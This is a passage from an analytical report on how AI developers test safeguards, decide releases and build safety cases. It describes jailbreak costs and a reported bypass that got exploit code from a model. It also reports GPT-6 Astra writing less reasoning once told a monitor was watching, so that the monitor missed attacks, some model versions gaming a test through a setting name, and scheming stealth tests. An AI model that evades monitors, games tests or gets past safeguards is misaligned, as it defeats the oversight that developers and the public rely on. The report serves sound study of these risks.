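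An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards is also still a long way from having a weapon. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), attack exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely check what a motivated person could have achieved with a search engine. That content may be wrong, incomplete or already in a textbook. Anthropic has tried to account for this in a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of the other three factors.

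### How much effort an attacker needs

For a long project such as building a biological weapon, the greatest worry is a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of finding one, counting an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models. It spent $58 to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field it tested, and $24 to find one for cybersecurity alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

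These costs are more useful than a pass or fail because a developer can compare them with the resources of the attackers it worries about. But they apply only to FAR.AI's tools and to attackers who put in little effort. For some models, expert attention increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The spread between models also matters to careful developers, because someone refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), proposes a minimum standard based on defences already in use. Several frontier models do not meet it.

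Developers often measure the effort spent attacking safeguards in hours of human work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a classifier system, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that got full answers to only seven of the questions would not have counted as a failure of the safeguards.

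In one of Anthropic's bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking the biological classifiers. They found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The safeguards looked strong based on those results alone.

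Anthropic built an automated attacker called Anvil. In October 2026, the company compared it with the best human submissions from bounties held between April and September. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifiers, Anvil won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. 智东西 reported that in separate cybersecurity tests, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model within three and a half hours.

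This helps Anthropic find and fix weaknesses before release, but it also makes the number of hours that human testers spent without success a less reliable measure of how well the safeguards hold. An attacker with a similar tool might need far less time, although Anthropic's engineers probably had advantages that an outsider would lack. A developer that reports hours of testing should also report what automated attackers achieved and how long it took to fix the weaknesses they found.

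### The cost of blocking legitimate work

Blocking every question about biology or computer security would stop nearly all misuse, but it would also stop vaccine researchers and the people who defend hospitals against hackers. The classifiers for Fable 5 have what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which means they block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger than it was for earlier models. The company also aimed to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it had better ways to limit this work to people it trusted.

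The classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of real traffic. Even at that low rate, most blocked requests could be legitimate, because malicious requests are rare too. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, ten of them malicious. The classifiers would block 5,000 requests, and even if those included all ten malicious ones, 99.8% would be legitimate. A developer therefore can't sensibly ban everyone whose request is blocked, which is one reason account monitoring has to look for repeated behavior.

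An average false-alarm rate across all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for a few users. If one request in a thousand concerned advanced biology, and the safeguards wrongly blocked half of those requests and no others, the average would be only 0.05%. Developers should report false alarms separately for the fields most affected.

Vetted access can reduce this drawback. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was expanding a programme that gives approved cybersecurity professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards. Protection then depends more on the vetting and on noticing if an attacker gains control of an approved user's account. The report published by GovAI recommends such programmes for biologists, with extra oversight to make up for the relaxed restrictions.

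### When the safeguards were off

Even a well-tested classifier gives no protection when it isn't running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers had not covered any traffic on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

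The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking and logging of suspicious exchanges. Vetting was also inadequate. Outside vendors had hired the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

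Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. The review suggests that serious misuse was rare, if it happened at all, though an automated search could miss a harmful project that looked like ordinary biology. The review also came too late for anyone to stop any misuse it found.

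Testers could not have found this gap by attacking the public version of Claude. To catch a similar gap, a developer needs a list of every route people can use to reach the model, including those for staff and contractors. It can then regularly send a known test request through each route and check that the classifier blocks it and that the people who review such incidents receive a record.

### Putting the parts together

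Developers need a way to turn these results into a judgement about risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how a hypothetical developer could do this. In its example, the threat is a novice with less than $30,000, and the developer has to keep the added risk below a set limit.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Hired attackers then try to get the protected model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The result is a curve for each attacker that relates the time spent to the number of requests answered.

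Repeatedly banning the attackers would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the length of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The developer then estimates the expected harm per year as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The risk that the model adds is *R* with the protected model available minus *R* without any model. Safeguards enter the formula by making the work take longer. If a novice could make *r* requests to an unprotected model in a certain time, getting the same help from the protected one takes that time plus *E*(*r*), the time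 spent evading the safeguards.

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that is impossible without the model. With an unprotected model, each needs 30 days of work for a 10% chance of success, and half are willing to work that long, so an average of 0.5 attacks succeed each year. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, and only one person in twenty will persist for all 120, the average falls to 0.05. The safeguards have cut the risk by 90%, even though a patient attacker can still get every answer.

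The result depends on guesses about how patient attackers are, and the paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. But the guesses are explicit, so a reviewer can change them. If a tool like Anvil cut the extra 90 days to two, most of the benefit in this example would disappear.

The developer therefore keeps testing after release, and promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation, the paper assumes that a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices still need time to complete their projects, so a one-month response is fast enough.

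The safety case also requires that the safeguards stay in place. The paper supports this partly by arguing that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. Anthropic's contractor gap came from inside the company, so a real safety case would need evidence that the safeguards are running everywhere, such as regular test requests and an alarm when logging stops.

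This kind of argument works best for slow projects that require many answers. A hacker might need only a few answers and could do serious damage in days, before the developer noticed the jailbreak. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem. A promise to respond within a month offers little protection against them, and the developer has to rely much more on controlling who gets access.

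## How test results have shaped actual releases

Since 2025, developers have had to decide several times what to do with a model that had crossed or might have crossed a capability threshold. The cases differ in how strong the evidence was, who made the decision and who got access. In some of them, important facts came out only afterwards.

### When developers could not rule a capability out

After Claude Opus 4's biological uplift trial, Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the protections of the third safety level. It had been able to rule this out for all its earlier models. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision. Anthropic released the model to paying users and developers on 22 May 2025, with new classifiers and tighter security for its weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same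 day, kept the lighter protections of the second level. For about 11 months, the biological classifiers missed conversations by Anthropic's contractors, which the company did not disclose until August 2026.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the model as High in biology, which required safeguards to be ready before launch. It released the product to paying subscribers. Three weeks later, it gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same label for much the same reasons. It released GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan, so the label did not visibly limit how many people got access.

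OpenAI's evidence was not much firmer a year later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company was still applying the High label as a precaution that September. Astra scored above the threshold on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. One was a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 48 correct answers (80%). The model answered 38 correctly (63%), but OpenAI also counted as correct the 16 questions it refused or deliberately answered incompletely, which raised the score to 90%. The model therefore has the tested ability only if it could have answered at least ten of those 16. This scoring is cautious, but it does not show whether the model helps novices.

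Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, between OpenAI's two launches. The model had reached an alert threshold for helping people with few resources cause mass casualties, but Google DeepMind had not concluded that it had reached the corresponding critical capability level. The company took precautions, continued testing and offered the model to subscribers to its most expensive plan. It probably limited access more because of the cost of running the model than because of the alert.

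The first of these decisions is the most expensive for each company. Once a developer has built classifiers for one model, extending them to the next probably costs much less than running a laboratory trial to find out whether they are needed, so the developer has little reason to run the trial.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was much more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after tests showed a leap in hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing. The company said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards.

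No capability threshold required this restriction. Anthropic's framework has no formal category for cyberattacks, so the company made one of its most restrictive release decisions outside that framework. It is reassuring that Anthropic could respond to a danger its framework left out, but outsiders had no published standard for checking the decision or telling when the restriction should end.

The size of the leap was also uncertain, because most of the early evidence came from a company with an interest in impressing its customers. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that estimate is right, models following the earlier trend would have reached the same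 level by about November. Restricting Mythos Preview could therefore give defenders a head start of several months, which would help only if they used it to fix their software.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5. The tests had raised concerns about hacking and biology. The model could find and exploit software flaws and carry out other stages of an attack, such as moving through a network after breaking in. In biology, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research.

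Anthropic responded with broad classifiers. When they flag a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. At launch, the classifiers flagged offensive security work and most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though a biologist would have encountered it far more often. The company also began keeping all customers' traffic on these models, including businesses' traffic, for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

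Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic planned a third configuration for selected biologists, which would remove the biology blocks and keep the cybersecurity ones.

The main uncertainty was how long the safeguards would hold. An outside bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect an attacker before much harm occurred. Anthropic made the release decision itself, although it had worked with the US government on testing and consulted the government about access to Mythos 5.

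### The government suspends access

Fable 5 was publicly available for three days. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either product, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive came from the Commerce Department and covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the directive, and described it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

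Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these comparisons are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

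Anthropic also argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard no frontier developer could meet, because nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

These are good arguments, but they come from the company that was losing business, and the government's letter did not detail its concern. Officials who learned of a bypass within days of the launch also could not have known immediately how extensive it was. Still, the directive was poorly suited to the problem, because it did not bar Americans, who could use a jailbreak just as easily as foreigners.

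On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The decision followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company promised the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

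### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began preparing for a Critical model before it was sure it had one. In early August 2026, the company concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If a model has Critical cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

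OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and had held back its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI could argue that the rule applied only once it had confirmed the capability, and that the stronger controls were in place by then. It did act before it was certain, which counts in its favour. But its September announcement describes the safeguards for a Critical model largely as goals. They must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI gave no measurable standard for meeting these goals, so an outsider can't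 easily tell whether it satisfied the condition for continuing.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

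#### What the tests showed

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 newer flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

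OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or direct its research. Astra, which could use up to 64 helper agents, took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, the model found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

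The system card also reports a more mixed result from Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not break into any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes its own experts' successes against two. OpenAI could probably have justified the lower label, but it chose the more demanding one.

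In biology, OpenAI judged Astra to be below Critical because it fell short on all four tests for that level. For example, it scored at most 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75, on predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI calls some of these thresholds preliminary and set them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had used the name of a software setting to work out how many correct answers to expect. In AI research, OpenAI placed Astra below High even though it fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's experiments.

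#### The argument for releasing it

OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted security work. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days.

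Most of these customers could not use the abilities that had made the model Critical. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of an exploit, while Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a system, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more when an account looked risky, and added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

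The case for broad release rests mainly on these restrictions and on evidence that Astra stays within its instructions better than its predecessor did. OpenAI also wants defenders to find flaws before attackers do. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These testers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so an outside attacker would probably have had more trouble finding the same jailbreaks.

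Monitoring is probably the weakest part of this case. OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to covertly underperform on a test. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade detection, but Astra also became harder to monitor without that instruction. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system and mentioned only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed many more of the attacks than when OpenAI didn't mention it. A second monitor, which could also see the model's actions, caught every attack. The monitoring system OpenAI uses for customers also sees actions, but it runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

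OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards, leaving out details that could help attackers. The precaution is reasonable, but it limits how well anyone else can judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures did not show the model was reliable in other settings. On 22 September it added two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it classed as High in cybersecurity. It gave them the previous generation's safeguards instead of Astra's stronger set, a difference that followed fairly directly from the difference in test results.

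### Anthropic's Model 2

By August 2026, Anthropic's staff were "heavily" using a model that was more capable than Mythos 5 but unavailable to the public. They used it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic calls it Model 2 in its August risk report, SiliconANGLE reported. The company considered it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

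Keeping a model in-house protects strongly against misuse by the public but much less against other dangers. A misaligned model that writes code and training data could plant flaws in the systems later models depend on. It could also speed up the development of those models before anyone has studied it properly. One of the Claude models that broke into outside organisations during testing was unreleased. If Anthropic had waited until a public launch to assess Model 2, it would have learned about any such problem only after using the model extensively.

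This is why both companies have moved some of their checks earlier. Anthropic reviews models before internal use. For Astra, OpenAI required a version of the model to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it, then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available as a coding agent. These checks are better timed, but outsiders have less opportunity to examine them. A public launch usually comes with a system card, whereas the public learned about Model 2 from a report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

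### Whether results have ever stopped a release

In these cases, test results mostly shaped the safeguards and the audience. They seldom determined whether the developer released the model at all.

| Model | Main protections | First audience | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Biological classifiers and stronger security | Paying users and developers | No announced delay |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | High safeguards for biology | Subscribers for the agent, all ChatGPT users for GPT-5 | No announced delay |
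| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Precautionary measures | Subscribers to the top plan | No announced delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted access | Selected defenders | Anthropic held back general release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Broad classifiers for Fable 5, restricted access for Mythos 5 | The public for Fable 5, vetted users for Mythos 5 | The government later interrupted access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stronger refusals, monitoring and restricted cyber abilities | Vetted organisations, then paying customers | OpenAI delayed parts of development and release |

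Mythos Preview is the strongest exception. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of what it could do. But the company always intended to release similar capabilities once its safeguards had improved, and it did so two months later.

Astra shows that a test result can also delay a release. It is hard to say how long the result delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and the Hugging Face incident caused some of the delay. OpenAI had also postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download, in July 2025 to run more safety tests. It released that model in August, after finding that the model stayed below High even when fine-tuned for dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

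Two other interruptions are weaker evidence of how capability tests affect releases. The government suspended Fable 5 over a reported flaw in its safeguards, and Anthropic did not attribute its November 2026 training delay to a particular test result.

None of these cases ended in a cancellation, but public cases are a biased sample. A developer that abandoned a model after alarming tests would have little reason to announce it. A company might also change a model's training in response to tests during development, so that the version with the worst results never becomes a candidate for release.

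The pattern also follows partly from how developers write their frameworks. Crossing a threshold usually obliges them to add safeguards, and they have to withhold the model only if those safeguards are inadequate, which the company normally judges for itself. How much the tests constrain releases is therefore easier to see when a developer's safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic waited before offering Mythos Preview's capabilities more widely, and OpenAI did the same with Astra. For the 2025 models, the developers had safeguards in place by launch, so those releases provide little evidence of whether they would have waited without them.

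## Arguing that a deployment is safe

OpenAI's leaders judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, but the public saw only a summary of their reasons. In a safety case, a developer writes out the whole argument so that a reviewer can check each step and see what evidence it depends on.

Engineers in other industries have used safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, regulators in energy and transport had mostly set rules for how companies should design their equipment. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and four colleagues at GovAI, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt this approach, because the rules did not make companies think through everything that could go wrong. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as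 unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways often have to approve a case before they grant a licence. There is little hard evidence that the method prevents accidents, though most practitioners think it works.

Buhl and her colleagues adapted the method to frontier AI in October 2024. Earlier that year, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure for writing a safety case and sorted the possible arguments into types.

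### Claims, evidence and doubts

The top claim of a safety case should name the system, the setting where people will use it, the harm the developer is ruling out, and the period for which the claim holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case claiming that a model available to anyone with a free account has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case expires once better tools, better prompting or further training improve the model by more than the developer allowed for.

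Clymer and colleagues use a looser limit as their example, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole deployment. If the deployment lasted a year, their limit would allow about ten thousand times as much risk. Both figures are only illustrations, but a developer that calls its model "safe enough" without giving a number could mean either.

Clymer and colleagues suggest building the case in six steps. The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including the software and people around the model, such as contractors who review suspicious answers. It then breaks the general claim that nothing catastrophic will happen into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving its servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting and divides the system into parts small enough to analyse. It then argues that no part could cause any of those outcomes by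 itself, and finally that the parts could not cause them together.

Suppose a developer wants to deploy a model for six months and claims that doing so will not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than one in 100,000. It supports this with three sub-claims: nobody can steal the weights, attackers cannot get useful answers past the classifiers in the time they are willing to spend, and the classifiers screen every request. Its evidence for the third is a log of test requests that the classifiers blocked.

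A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument. For example, contractors might be able to reach the model by a route that the test requests never used, as happened at Anthropic. The developer can test that route, narrow the claim to exclude contractors, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it accepts that risk. If it does none of these, the sub-claim fails and the top claim loses its support.

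Evidence also needs an argument connecting it to the claim. A model that fails 40 hacking exercises may still be able to break into a power station's network, so the developer needs to show that the exercises are no harder than that task. Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier sketch of a safety case for leaving out this step. The sketch stated that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks and then only listed evidence.

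A developer that has followed its safety framework does not yet have a safety case. Buhl and colleagues think it must also justify the framework. Google DeepMind, for instance, would have to defend its rule that a model poses an acceptable risk if it reaches none of the framework's capability levels.

### What a capability audit supplies

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby, is in jail, or is someone who does not steal. Similarly, a developer can argue that an AI system is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the system can be trusted not to cause it.

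The table lists the things a developer has to show for each argument, largely following Clymer and colleagues, and marks which of those things a capability audit supplies.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Does a capability audit supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable | The testers thought of the methods that an attacker, or the model itself, would use | Blank |
| | The model fails at safe substitute tasks | Supplied |
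| | It still fails after fine-tuning on those tasks | Supplied, if the testers fine-tuned it |
| | A model that fails at the substitutes would also fail at the real thing | Blank |
| | The model will stay unable until the case expires | Partly, if it failed by a wide margin |
| Safeguards prevent the harm | Nobody can steal the weights | Blank |
| | Neither users nor the model can get past the safeguards | Partly, by showing how able an opponent the safeguards face |
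| | The safeguards cover every route to the model | Blank |
| The model can be trusted | It behaves well in a wide range of situations | Blank |
| | It is not merely waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave | Partly, if it is too weak to plan such a deception |
| | It will go on behaving well in real use | Blank |
| Any of the three | The harm, the limit on risk, the setting and the expiry date are clear and well chosen | Blank |

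A capability audit fully supplies only two of these twelve items, both part of the inability argument. Clymer and colleagues rated capability testing as practical and potentially very strong evidence, but expected it to stop working as models improved. A model that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy could probably also do something dangerous.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that deployment is safe because of safeguards, as in the example safety case for misuse, or because the model can be trusted. Trust is particularly hard to establish. Suppose that one request in ten million makes a model misbehave catastrophically. A test with 100,000 requests would miss the problem about 99% of the time, but a service that handles ten million requests a day would encounter it about once a day. Real users may also try things that no tester did. To argue from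 trust, a developer needs tests of the model's propensity to misbehave, such as those that Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) ran on Gemini models in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*.

Clymer and colleagues also describe a fourth argument, deference, for systems too complex for people to assess. The developer would rely on assessments from AI advisers that it had good reason to trust. Capability tests could show whether the advisers' judgement was good enough, but not whether they were honest. Developers can combine arguments, as Anthropic does for misalignment.

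### The case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument, which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company assumed for the sake of argument that the model might have such aims, so it did not have to show that the model could be trusted.

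Google DeepMind first argued that a model would need two abilities to scheme successfully. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans. The model would also need at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. Google DeepMind then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, which is enough to rule out severe harm if such harm really requires both.

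*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Google DeepMind's separate tests of the two abilities. In the situational awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could reach its goal only by changing its own environment. For instance, it might have to turn off a swear-word filter before it could write an angry email. The model had 50 attempts at each of the eleven tests and never succeeded on eight of them. Its highest success rate was 42%, on a task in which it had to give itself access to more tools.

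In the stealth tests, the model had to pursue a devious goal without raising suspicion. In one test, it handled customer support tickets and could resolve more of them by cheating, but had to keep an overseer from noticing. The model did poorly on three of the five tests. On the other two, it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, which was similar to human performance.

Because the model's results on stealth were mixed, the argument depended mainly on its poor situational awareness. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below its first critical level for deceptive alignment. A model at that level has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company could not rule out a significant loss of human control without extra safeguards.

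The eight tests without a success are limited evidence, because a model that fails 50 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, and a model used throughout a large company might get thousands of opportunities. But the testers saw that the model often failed to find a credible strategy and sometimes struggled with long plans, which makes a hidden ability to scheme less likely. An outside group similarly found that the model was about as capable of scheming as other models, and that it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe in the runs where it did scheme.

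The two groups also tested different versions of the model. Google DeepMind ran its stealth and awareness tests on a March 2025 preview and applied its conclusion to versions up to June, while the outside group tested a May preview. If later training had improved the model's situational awareness, the March tests would not have detected it.

### Six reviewers, three months

Clymer and colleagues proposed that outside experts should write a "risk case" against each safety case, so that the two sides could argue as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Organised opposition is still a useful idea, and a team of six tried something similar on the Gemini case.

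*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which the team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for its clear argument and for publishing its tests, but they also found gaps that they thought were too serious for a decision with such high stakes.

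#### The missing definitions

Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm. In another paper, it had said that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a definition, so they wrote their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also could not tell exactly which system the case covered. An AI agent working in a company has tools, stored memories, permissions, monitors and human supervisors, all of which affect what it can do. The reviewers listed eleven components and thought that the tests had examined only one, the language model itself. The setting was also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

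Despite these objections, a reader can still accept that the model was unlikely to scheme successfully with the tools it had in the tests. The evidence is much weaker for an agent with long-term memory and access to the software that Google sends to billions of devices. The top claim was also too broad, since it ruled out severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model. Google DeepMind could mostly fix this by adding the words "by scheming".

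#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers next challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, though Knight's loss is too small to qualify.

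Both incidents were accidents, which limits how much we can learn from them about scheming. Unlike the people at CrowdStrike, a scheming model would probably have to hide its intentions and work out which error would do the most damage.

Even so, the CrowdStrike outage contradicts the premise as Google DeepMind stated it, because a single bad change got through ordinary checks and did enormous damage. The outage also casts doubt on whether a saboteur would need to be as stealthy as the best humans, since a deliberate flaw can look just like a mistake. The company can therefore no longer rely on the model's lack of exceptional stealth.

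The argument from situational awareness holds up better against this objection. A model that does not understand where its code will run would struggle to choose a flaw for the effects that flaw would have. The reviewers reply that the model might not have to work this out, because its instructions, its memory or a careless employee could supply the information. Google DeepMind would have to test the whole agent, with its memory and tools, to resolve this serious doubt.

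#### The limits of the tests

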